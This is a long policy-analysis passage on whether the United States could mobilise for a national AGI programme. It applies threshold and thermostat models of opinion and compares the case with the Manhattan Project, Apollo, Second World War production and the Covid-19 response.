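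Some people argue that a country must race to develop advanced AI because a rival's superintelligence could threaten its survival, while others argue for a halt because anyone's superintelligence could. A public that accepted both warnings would face calls for opposite exceptional measures.

Critics of securitisation theory object that its founders paid much more attention to the speech than to its audience. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, the theory assumes an audience that can only accept or refuse. A legislature can also bargain, or approve funding while refusing secrecy. The theory is therefore better at describing how emergency powers become acceptable than at predicting which warnings people will believe.

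### How agreement can spread or stall

Leaders watch one another before they commit, and a small difference in how cautious they are can decide whether any agreement forms. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Granovetter used a riot as his main example but meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices between two options.

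Suppose the 100 people are US senators deciding whether to publicly support a national AI programme. One has a threshold of 0 and will support it alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The senator with threshold 0 declares support, so the senator with threshold 1 joins. Those two are enough for the senator with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

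If the senator with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the senator with threshold 0 would still declare support, but nobody would be willing to join a single supporter, so the process would stop there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would describe a unanimous Senate in the first case and a single supporter in the second, although 99 of the 100 senators have the same thresholds in both.

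Granovetter wrote the general rule as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at or below x. If 60% have acted, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have acted by the next step. The process stops when a step adds nobody.

Granovetter also found a sudden jump when the thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, rather than being evenly spaced. Roughly six people out of 100 joined when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread, was just below about 12.2, and nearly everyone joined when it was just above that.

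Personal ties can also matter. In another of his examples, a person will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted, and 48 people have. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have acted, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Similarly, a senator may join early because trusted colleagues have.

Researchers can rarely measure a person's threshold before that person acts. David Dozier tried to overcome this problem using records of when women in 23 rural Korean villages adopted family planning. Granovetter reports that Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse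 when they explained less than half. Granovetter urged caution even about the successes, because Dozier could not have measured some of the circumstances before the events he was predicting.

The model also assumes that people who join once enough others have joined will not leave as support grows. This assumption often fails in party politics. A senator may join a programme that 30 colleagues from her own party support, then back out when the other party's leader adopts it. In a strongly divided legislature, support could therefore fail to spread beyond one party. Granovetter accepted that the model is of little use when most people would act whatever others did, or would never act.

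A bandwagon can also hide what people think. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Similarly, many senators in a unanimous vote for an AI programme could have private doubts but not want to be the last to join. Such a consensus might collapse as quickly as it formed.

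### Why support can fall once a government acts

When a government does act, it may satisfy the demand that made action possible. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which signals for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. Christopher Wlezien's later formula for salience counts only the size of the gap between what people want and what they have. His thermostat model also counts the direction:

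demand for more policy = preferred level − actual level

Suppose we measure a government's effort to build AI on a scale from 0 to 100, and the typical voter wants 50. If the actual level is 40, demand for more effort is +10. If the government then mobilises and the level rises to 70, demand falls to −20, and voters want it to do less. A pollster would find that opinion had turned against the programme, although the typical voter still wants 50.

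To keep public support, leaders of a mobilisation must raise the level of effort the public prefers about as fast as they raise the actual level. In this example, if a Chinese breakthrough raised the preferred level to 80, demand would return to +10 even at the higher actual level.

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little" to get net support for more spending. For each 1% Congress added to defence appropriations after inflation, net support for more defence spending was about 2.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. For social programmes as a group, the effect was only 0.18 points.

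Americans' preferred level of defence spending also changed with their view of the Soviet Union. When net dislike of the country rose by 10 points, net support for more defence spending rose by about 6.6 points that year and another 6 the next. On these estimates, an increase of just under 5% in defence appropriations would have cancelled that rise in support. A rival can therefore raise public demand for a programme, but a large mobilisation could quickly satisfy the extra demand.

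A priority must also come ahead of other aims, and Wlezien found a little evidence of this. When a greater Soviet threat made people want more defence spending, their support for more social spending fell, but only by about 1 point for every 10-point rise in demand for defence. Changes in demand for social spending had no clear effect on demand for defence.

Wlezien also estimated that the amount of spending people wanted grew by about 4% to 8% a year after inflation. A government that increased its AI budget gradually might therefore meet little resistance, but a mobilisation may multiply a budget within a year or two.

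These results come from only 15 years of American budgets, and Wlezien found no reliable public response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, probably because people learned little about those decisions. Spending on AI laboratories might escape public notice in the same way, but a new data centre or a higher electricity bill would be harder to miss. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who helped to develop the model, report that news coverage is a good guide to where policy is heading and that the public as a whole, not only experts, responds to it.

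### Six conditions to test

Together, these theories suggest six conditions that should make a country more likely to put one aim ahead of the rest, though none provides a formula. If a mobilisation went ahead without one of the conditions, that condition is not necessary, and if one failed with all six present, the list is incomplete. A fair test also has to rely on what people believed when they made the decision, because a project that succeeded always looks feasible afterwards.

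1. The goal looks feasible. Policymakers need a proposal that they think would work before a window closes, and "build AGI" is harder to judge than "build more power stations".
2. Delay looks dangerous. There must be a reason to act now and to accept exceptional measures. Importance alone is not enough, since an important aim can usually wait until next year.
3. Leaders agree. They must agree on what to do as well as on how serious the issue is, and the agreement has to cross party lines if the programme is to survive an election.
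4. The public supports the effort, or at least tolerates it. This has to stay true after the programme has grown, when the thermostat would lead one to expect support to fall.
5. The costs fall where people accept them. A national majority may not help if the people who bear the costs can block construction.
6. Some institution has the money and the authority. An agency that can sign contracts and settle disputes can keep working after public attention has moved elsewhere, while a president's speech or a commission's report cannot do either.

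## Did the Manhattan Project and Apollo depend on political consensus?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the commissioners who asked Congress for an AGI programme both took the Manhattan Project as their model, while others would rather copy Apollo. Both programmes moved a great deal of money and talent to one technical aim within a few years, but neither started because voters asked for it. When the bomb project became serious in late 1941, eleven people set the policy and directed the work. Most members of Congress later funded it without knowing what it was. Apollo was public from the start, but for most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the cost.

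### From Einstein's letter to a full effort

The bomb project moved slowly for its first two years. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium could make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb, and that Germany might already be interested. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a Uranium Committee. The committee was led by Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards bureau, and its first grant was $6,000.

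Szilard was still angry about this when he wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a planned conversation with the government's chief science administrator. He wrote that the United States had been far ahead of other countries in October 1939 and had presumably lost that lead, and he blamed administrators for their attitude towards the scientists. He was not a neutral judge, but he was right that little had happened.

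In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of a rare form of uranium, not tons. A British committee code-named MAUD checked the idea and concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds would be enough and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Briggs locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

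Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran Roosevelt's new office for scientific research, took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, when the United States was still at peace. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could work and what it would cost, but not to start production without permission.

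According to Atomic Archive, a group of five was now responsible for policy: Bush, Wallace, the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the head of the Army. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry Smyth names seven people who directed the work itself. Bush and Conant were in both groups, so with Roosevelt there were eleven people in all.

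Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Roosevelt tentatively approved building the bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval in December 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Between the two approvals, the Army took over the project and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

By late 1944, the Manhattan Project had lost its original reason for hurrying, because Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the laboratory at Los Alamos after hearing this, but hardly anyone else did. By then the project had factories, a large staff and a budget, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

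### What Congress knew

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. The War Department had to get this money from Congress without explaining what it was for.

*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson 1945) describes how the department funded the project. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, wrote it in February 1945, five months before the first test. The money came from funds that Congress had voted for Army engineers and for speeding up war production. When the department needed more, Patterson and General Marshall told a House subcommittee, in secret and off the record, that an important project made the large sums necessary. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, Patterson told another subcommittee that the project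 had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members did not object.

Some other members of Congress were less patient. About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and constituents had complained about waste and expensive housing. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington state. Then Albert Engel, a Republican congressman, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two other congressmen and told them that the country's most capable companies were doing the work and that he himself did not know what the work was. He then advised Stimson to give Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while.

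Accounts differ on how much congressional leaders knew. The Congressional Research Service, citing Groves and other experts, says that leaders gave the War Department a "blank check" in February 1944 while remaining "completely in the dark". But the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, also citing Groves, says that the leaders of both houses knew the project was important and hid its funding in larger bills. Patterson's memorandum confirms that Stimson had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders about a year earlier, but not what he told them. Most other members knew less. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 without realising it. Truman learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died and he became president.

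The Manhattan Project relied on secrecy instead of public support, and the war made that secrecy possible. Politicians could be confident that voters wanted to win the war, even though they could not know whether voters wanted an atomic bomb. A legislator who held up a war project without knowing its purpose risked being blamed for a defeat.

Even then, the secrecy was far from complete. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that there were more than 1,500 leak investigations. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose intelligence service knew far more about the project than most of Congress did. Aschenbrenner wants a government AGI project partly to keep out spies, but this evidence suggests that a government site would not guarantee that.

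### From Sputnik to the Moon speech

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his worries about national security "one iota". Photographs from American spy planes had suggested to him that critics were exaggerating the Soviet lead in missiles, but he couldn't say so in public.

Newspapers treated Sputnik as a humiliation. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings that November into how the country had fallen behind, and in December an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras. According to a 1959 assessment on NASA's website, Sputnik's most important effect on world opinion was a "revolutionary revision" of estimates of Soviet power. Eisenhower partly gave way in 1958 by signing the law that created NASA, a civilian space agency, but he would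 not pay for a Moon landing. He later said that anybody who would spend $40 billion on a Moon race for national prestige was "nuts", according to Human Progress.

Sputnik led to the creation of NASA within a year, but the decision to go to the Moon took another three years and a new president. A national programme prompted by an "AGI Sputnik" could face a similar delay.

John F. Kennedy hesitated as well. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy considered a Moon landing but put off the decision because its estimated cost exceeded $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. The following week a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro's government at the Bay of Pigs. During the invasion Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, how to catch up with the Soviets in space.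 In a memorandum on 20 April he asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or some other project.

Johnson consulted NASA, the Defense Department, a few businessmen and a leading senator from each party. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress agreed with little debate, and NASA's budget roughly doubled in each of the next two years.

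Kennedy could give that speech six weeks after Gagarin's flight because a proposal for a Moon landing already existed. John Logsdon, a historian of the decision, rejects the story that Kennedy's advisers invented the landing over a weekend in May, since NASA had been planning one before Kennedy took office. The episode fits John Kingdon's theory of policy windows well, because two embarrassments in a week gave Kennedy a motive to adopt a plan that had already been worked out.

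Agreement among political leaders weakened long before the Moon landing. As costs grew, Democrats who wanted more social spending and Republicans who wanted a smaller government both became uneasy, according to Scientific American. Kennedy told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was not that interested in space and that the point was to beat the Soviets. In 1963 he proposed going to the Moon with them. After he was assassinated that November, it became harder for politicians to abandon his promise.

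NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, before Apollo had flown a crew. Scientific American gives a figure of $5.3 billion for 1965, while the Congressional Research Service puts the peak at $4.5 billion in 1966. Spending then fell quickly as the Vietnam War and the needs of American cities competed for the money. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

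### What the public thought of Apollo

Apollo was less popular in the 1960s than many people now remember. Roger Launius's *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003) reports that in surveys throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Launius found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once, in July 1969, when astronauts first walked on the Moon, and even then the figure was 53%.

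In May 1961, the month of Kennedy's speech, Gallup told 3,449 people that sending a man to the Moon would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 per person, and asked whether they would like to see this amount spent, according to the National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014). Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* reports that 33% said yes and 58% were opposed.

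Later questions, collected by Gallup, HuffPost, the magazine The New Atlantis and others, brought similar answers.

| Date | Question, in brief | Yes | No | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Should the country "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% | 66% ("not too important") | The New Atlantis |
| 1965 | Should it do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first? | 39% | not given | Gallup |
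| 1967 | Is it important to try to get there before Russia? | 33% | not given | The New Atlantis |
| 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | about a third | not given | National Research Council |
| 1967 | Do you support landing a man on the Moon? | 43% | 46% | HuffPost |
| 1969 | Was Apollo worth its cost? | 53% | not given | Launius |
| 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | 56% | The New Atlantis |

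Some of these questions made Apollo look more expensive than it was. The programme cost $19.4 billion, about half the price that Gallup quoted in 1961. Four billion dollars a year for nine years comes to $36 billion, close to what all of NASA spent in that period. Support was higher when pollsters left the price out. In May 1961 it was twice as high, according to The New Atlantis, and in 1969 a General Electric survey found that 68% approved of sending a man into space, as Marist Poll reports. But support that disappears when people hear the price does little to protect a programme when budgets are tight.

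Voters cared less than presidents about beating the Soviets. In a 1965 poll that asked people to choose three top priorities for the government, only 4% picked reaching the Moon before Russia. When people were asked that year to choose between spending on space and spending on something else, such as removing salt from seawater, small majorities preferred the alternative every time. The New Atlantis also compared answers to a question about the actual programme with answers to one that imagined no Russians in space. The rivalry seemed to raise support slightly, but the comparison is rough because only the first question mentioned the cost.

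Launius concluded that Kennedy chose Apollo for political reasons connected with the Cold War, and that the public merely acquiesced. This was close to a permissive consensus, since few voters considered Apollo a top priority but few opposed it strongly enough to punish the politicians who funded it.

After the Moon landings, the share of Americans who said they had been worth it rose from 47% in 1979 to 66% in 1994 and 71% in 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014). Supporters of an AI programme could reasonably hope for a similar rise in approval, but they would first have to keep the programme funded for years while most people thought it cost too much, and it would have to succeed.

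### What the two programmes cost

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, then researchers at Cambridge and Copenhagen, used both programmes to estimate what a government might spend on AGI. They put each programme's peak spending at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). They cite a Congressional Research Service comparison that gives the same figure, so the two sources are not independent.

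| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Length | 5 fiscal years | 14 fiscal years |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Apollo received $3.0 billion in 1966, just under 0.4% of American GDP, which was roughly $800 billion. That figure excludes NASA's other work, which is why people sometimes quote much higher shares for the space programme of the 1960s.

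The figure for the bomb also holds up, but the Congressional Research Service's date for the peak, 1946, looks wrong. If the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending in the same year, federal spending must have been about 40% of GDP. It was that high in 1944 and 1945 but had fallen to about a quarter by 1946, so the percentages fit the last years of the war better.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were the country's top priorities in authority, but not in spending. Groves obtained an AAA rating, the highest in the wartime system for allocating materials, and in 1962 Kennedy gave Apollo a DX rating, which the commissioners also want for AI. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project took only 1% of government spending and Apollo about 2.2%.

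Matching Apollo's peak spending of 0.4% of GDP would cost the US government about $120 billion a year today. Large technology companies already plan to spend several times that on data centres and other equipment, so the government would be adding to a larger private effort.

### When a crash programme can work

Levin and Maas asked when spending on that scale would bring AGI closer. They argued that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. Too much of the basic science was missing for anyone to know which tasks to fund. By 1942, scientists could list those tasks, from separating uranium to shaping the explosives.

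Levin and Maas call this later stage a "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. As a field approaches the runway, the problem's "surface area", or how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once, changes.

A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows why this matters:

T = s + d/k

Here T is the time to completion, s is the years of work that people must do in sequence because each step depends on the one before, d is the years of work that they can divide up, and k is how many times larger the programme's resources become. Suppose a project needs ten years at present funding. A tenfold budget cuts the total to 8.2 years if eight of those years are sequential, and to 2.8 years if only two are.

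The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had a plausible technical path when leaders committed to them. The MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and outlined a plant to make its fuel. American scientists could then pursue several ways of making the fuel at once, which reduced the damage if one failed. In 1961 NASA still had to design most of its equipment, but the physics of reaching the Moon was well understood.

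For AGI, Levin and Maas described three possibilities:

- Researchers are not yet on the runway, but will reach it after more basic research.
- They are already on it, perhaps because larger versions of existing systems will be enough.
- There is no runway, because AGI will depend on one last idea that money can't hurry.

In 2020 they thought the first was the most likely, partly because no AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have afforded it. The two researchers reasoned that if insiders believed money would be enough to produce AGI, somebody would be spending it.

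Companies now spend far more than that, so by the same reasoning the case for being on the runway is much stronger than it was. Their spending is still weak evidence, since they may expect to profit from systems well short of AGI. Governments have also misjudged the timing before. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI.

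AI also appears to pass some of the other tests for a runway, because progress depends heavily on equipment that money can buy and developers can test new systems quickly. It most clearly fails the test of having an agreed list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to the goal. The bomb project had such a list in 1942.

The boom in private spending also weakens the case for a government programme. Levin and Maas imagined one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich countries could afford. Ten times what the largest companies now spend would be trillions of dollars a year, so k in the formula would be much closer to 1 than to 10, and even a well-timed programme would save less time.

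Levin and Maas also concluded that governments can cooperate on AI as long as each believes that no amount of money would get it to AGI quickly. Once one government changes its mind, it will assume that its rivals can do the same, and may start work on AGI at once, even if it is not sure. Leaders could therefore reach agreement very suddenly, as Roosevelt's advisers did in the autumn of 1941, and they could be wrong about the science.

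### Which programme is the better model for AI?

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, want a large national programme. Their paper, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), rejects the Manhattan Project as the model and prefers Apollo.

The first is trust. They argue that secret military development would concentrate power and make people suspicious of AI, and that people do not adopt technology they distrust. They blame nuclear power's troubles partly on its association with the bomb. But Americans were enthusiastic about nuclear power in 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, so its origins in a secret weapons project cannot be the whole explanation. Secrecy would also be harder today, since large data centres are difficult to hide.

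Second, they see AGI as useful in many fields, whereas the bomb had one use. A country would gain most by spreading AI through its schools, hospitals and businesses, and inventing it first would not be enough. This challenges the race argument's premise that the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage. If Aschenbrenner is right about that premise, spreading AI through small businesses matters little.

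Their third reason is that an openly military project could provoke a race with China, which the United States would like to avoid and might lose, because China is very good at building power stations and other large infrastructure. They expect a peaceful scientific programme to be less provocative. Apollo was civilian and open, but Kennedy started it to beat the Soviet Union, and everyone knew that. A Chinese official would probably judge even a civilian American AGI programme by what it could do.

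Chessen and Martell also hope that an Apollo-style programme would unite the nation, but polls from the 1960s give little support for that. Apollo's openness let people see what it cost, and most of them objected. Chessen and Martell's programme would also be much less focused than Apollo, whose main task was to land people on the Moon and bring them back. It would teach people to use AI, apply it to health care and government, fund alternative research, improve safety, collect data, expand energy production and conduct diplomacy with China.

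The Congressional Research Service made a similar objection in 2009 to people who wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, and its results had to sell in the market. Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent about $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy research, nearly as much as on the other two programmes together, but achieved less. AI resembles energy in both respects, because it has many uses and most of its customers are private.

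Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo shows how to tell when an AGI program has succeeded. Everyone at the test site in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and hundreds of millions of people watched the Moon landing on television in 1969. AGI has no agreed test, and even the commissioners' definition of it was unclear. A president could declare success early, or a company could claim that the goal was still a year away to keep its contracts. Legislators deciding whether to renew the money would have no clear event on which to base their decision.

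A government could fix this by choosing a narrower goal, such as a system that passes a published set of tests in scientific research. That would help with accountability, but companies would train their systems specifically to pass the tests, and a system could pass without giving the country the military or economic advantage that justified the programme.

### The two cases and the six conditions

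Measured against the six conditions from the theories of agenda-setting, the two programmes look different.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| The goal looks feasible | No in 1939, yes after the British findings of 1941 | Yes, though cost estimates ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion |
| Delay looks dangerous | Yes, because of a possible German bomb | Yes to Kennedy and Congress, no to most voters |
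| Leaders agree | Yes, among the few who knew | Broadly in 1961, less so by 1963 |
| The public supports or tolerates it | People supported the war but did not know about the bomb | People tolerated it but rarely thought it worth the cost |
| The costs fall where people accept them | The war budget hid most of them | Taxpayers shared them, and many states gained jobs |
| An institution has money and authority | The Army Corps of Engineers | NASA |

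Neither programme needed active public support. Both needed leaders who agreed, a plan that experts believed in and an organisation that could carry it out, and the bomb project made no serious progress until it had all three. Two successes cannot show that these conditions are enough, however, because other programmes may have met them, failed and been forgotten.

AI differs most from both precedents in the conditions on public tolerance and cost. In 1942, during the war, the government seized farmland in Tennessee to build Oak Ridge, the bomb project's largest site, and gave families a few weeks to leave without telling them why. Apollo's launch sites and laboratories brought money to the places that hosted them. An AI programme would have to build in many places at once, in peacetime, and the people living there would know what the buildings were for.

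## What do wartime, pandemic and failed mobilisations show?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of national output in their most expensive year, so most Americans gave up little for them. American production for the Second World War took about 40%, and in 2020 state governments closed much of the economy to slow Covid-19. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that AI will follow the pattern of the war and the pandemic, in which the United States seems "asleep at the wheel" and then the government acts all at once. Presidents and legislators have also called for wartime efforts on energy and climate, but those calls produced no mobilisation.

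### The build-up before Pearl Harbor

The American government was already preparing for war when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Early in 1939 Congress provided about half a billion dollars for military expansion. It then appropriated over $8 billion in 1940 and $26 billion in 1941, according to Schubert's official Army history of the mobilisation. The first peacetime draft became law in September 1940, and the Army reached 1.5 million people by mid-1941.

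American leaders barely agreed on mobilising before the country entered the Second World War. In 1939 Roosevelt set up a board to advise on converting the economy to war, then dropped it after six weeks because the public objected that it had no members from labour or farming. In August 1941 the House voted 203 to 202 to keep draftees in the Army for another 18 months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. ProQuest's *77th Congress* treats that vote as a sign of lasting isolationism, although the same Congress had agreed in March to supply weapons to countries fighting Germany. Schubert writes that full mobilisation remained "politically impossible". Military planners thought defeating the country's likely enemies could cost $150 billion, more than the economy produced in a year.

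American voters' support for intervening in the Second World War depended on the scenario in the poll question. Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls April – October 1941* shows that in April 1941, 81% of Americans with an opinion would have voted to stay out of the war, yet 68% would have favoured entering it if it appeared certain that nothing else could defeat Germany and Italy. Only 41% wanted the Navy to guard ships carrying war materials to Britain, but 71% did if Britain would otherwise lose.

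Historians still argue about these answers. Matthew Connelly has written that Roosevelt deceived a public that largely opposed the war. Rauchway (2025), in *Historians and the isolationists*, replies that throughout 1941 about 65% of the public thought it was more important to defeat Germany, even at the risk of war, than to stay out, which was close to Roosevelt's policy. Both sets of polls make sense if most people hoped to avoid the war but would accept it if they had to.

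Pearl Harbor convinced almost all Americans that they had to go to war. Gallup found that 97% approved of declaring war on Japan, and only one member of Congress voted against it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Great Debate*. The attack built support quickly because millions of people had already decided what they would do if war became unavoidable. The attack also left little doubt about whom to fight.

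### What all-out priority looked like

US defence spending rose from 1.6% of GDP in 1940 to 5% in 1941, 16% in 1942 and 32% in 1943, and peaked at 37% in 1945, according to Tassava's economic history of the war. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), which measures spending differently, gives more than 40% for both 1943 and 1944. Spending 40% of US GDP on AI today would cost about $12 trillion a year.

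Much of America's war output in World War II came from making less of other things. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996), total industrial output grew by 25% between 1941 and 1945, less than half as fast as between 1921 and 1925, so there was no production "miracle". Tanks and aircraft came from converted factories and from new ones, most of which the government paid for. Car makers resisted converting because they feared losing customers to rivals that kept making cars, and they converted fully only in 1942.

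The costs of the war reached nearly every household. The number of people who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and the government limited prices and wages. But the war also gave people jobs, and the number of unemployed fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. An AI programme would struggle to make up for its costs with jobs in the same way, because one of its purposes would be to do work that people now do.

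Even in the Second World War, government, business and unions in the United States kept fighting one another. In *Destructive Creation*, the historian Mark Wilson calls business and government "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners" (reviewed in Duncan, 2017). The War Production Board, created in January 1942, never fully controlled the military's demands, and Roosevelt had to put a stronger office above it in May 1943.

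Union leaders promised not to strike, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14,781 work stoppages between Pearl Harbor and August 1945, involving 6.7 million workers. Most were short. In 1943, the year of a huge coal strike, stoppages took up only 0.15% of available working time, according to the Bureau's *Strikes in 1943* (1944). Congress responded to the strikes by passing a law, over Roosevelt's veto, that let the president seize factories and mines.

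The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes the best-known seizure. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office after he refused to sign a union contract. A poll found that 60% of Americans disagreed with the seizure, and the government gave the company back two weeks after a House committee began to investigate. Americans who had accepted conscription and much higher taxes still objected when the government took over a retail chain. Likewise, agreement that AI is the top priority would not settle whether the government could take over an AI company.

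### Covid-19: a fast agreement that soon split

Aschenbrenner's account of Covid begins in late February 2020, when he was buying masks and betting that share prices would fall. He recalls that the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. California told its residents to stay at home on 19 March, and more than 40 states had done the same by early April.

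Congress acted just as quickly. On 25 March the Senate voted 96–0 for the CARES Act, which provided over $2 trillion for households, businesses and health care. That was about 10% of GDP, so Aschenbrenner's figures for the speed and the money are roughly right.

The agreement on restrictions lasted about a month. On 17 April Trump called on his supporters to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, three states whose Democratic governors had ordered people to stay at home. The agreement on money lasted longer. Senators of both parties backed another large relief law in December, but in March 2021 Congress passed a further $1.9 trillion in relief without any Republican votes. Reported Covid deaths in the United States had already passed 449,000 by early February.

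The part of the response that most resembles a national AI programme was Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to develop vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how it saved time:

- It backed six vaccine candidates that used several different methods, so that one failure would not end the effort.
- Companies combined or overlapped phases of their clinical trials.
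- They began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, the doses would be wasted, but if it worked, nobody would have to wait for a factory.
- Officials gave priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to 18 supply contracts, and Army engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories.

The government announced the operation on 15 May 2020, and the first Americans received an authorised vaccine on 14 December. According to BioCentury, a trade publication, sceptics had pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years. But production was slower than promised. The operation's scientific head had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number.

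By the end of that year the two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, less than 1% of what the CARES Act provided and about 0.06% of GDP. Nearly all the money that impressed Aschenbrenner went to people and businesses that the shutdown had hurt. Covid is good evidence that Congress will borrow trillions of dollars and distribute them across the country in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that it would spend trillions on chips and power stations.

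### Does the Covid comparison fit AI?

Covid also spread far faster than a political argument can develop. In mid-March 2020, confirmed American cases were doubling roughly every three days, a rate that multiplies them about a thousandfold in a month. A danger that doubled every six months would take five years to grow as much. At that pace, supporters of an AI programme would have longer to prepare, but so would its opponents, and voters could get used to each new system before the next one arrived.

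The harm was also personal, because people knew someone who was ill or saw hospitals filling up, and staying at home directly protected them and their families. Hardly anybody wanted the virus to spread, so people disagreed about how much to give up to stop it. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials respond to frightening AI by building more powerful AI. Based on Covid, one could equally predict that a frightened country would shut its data centres.

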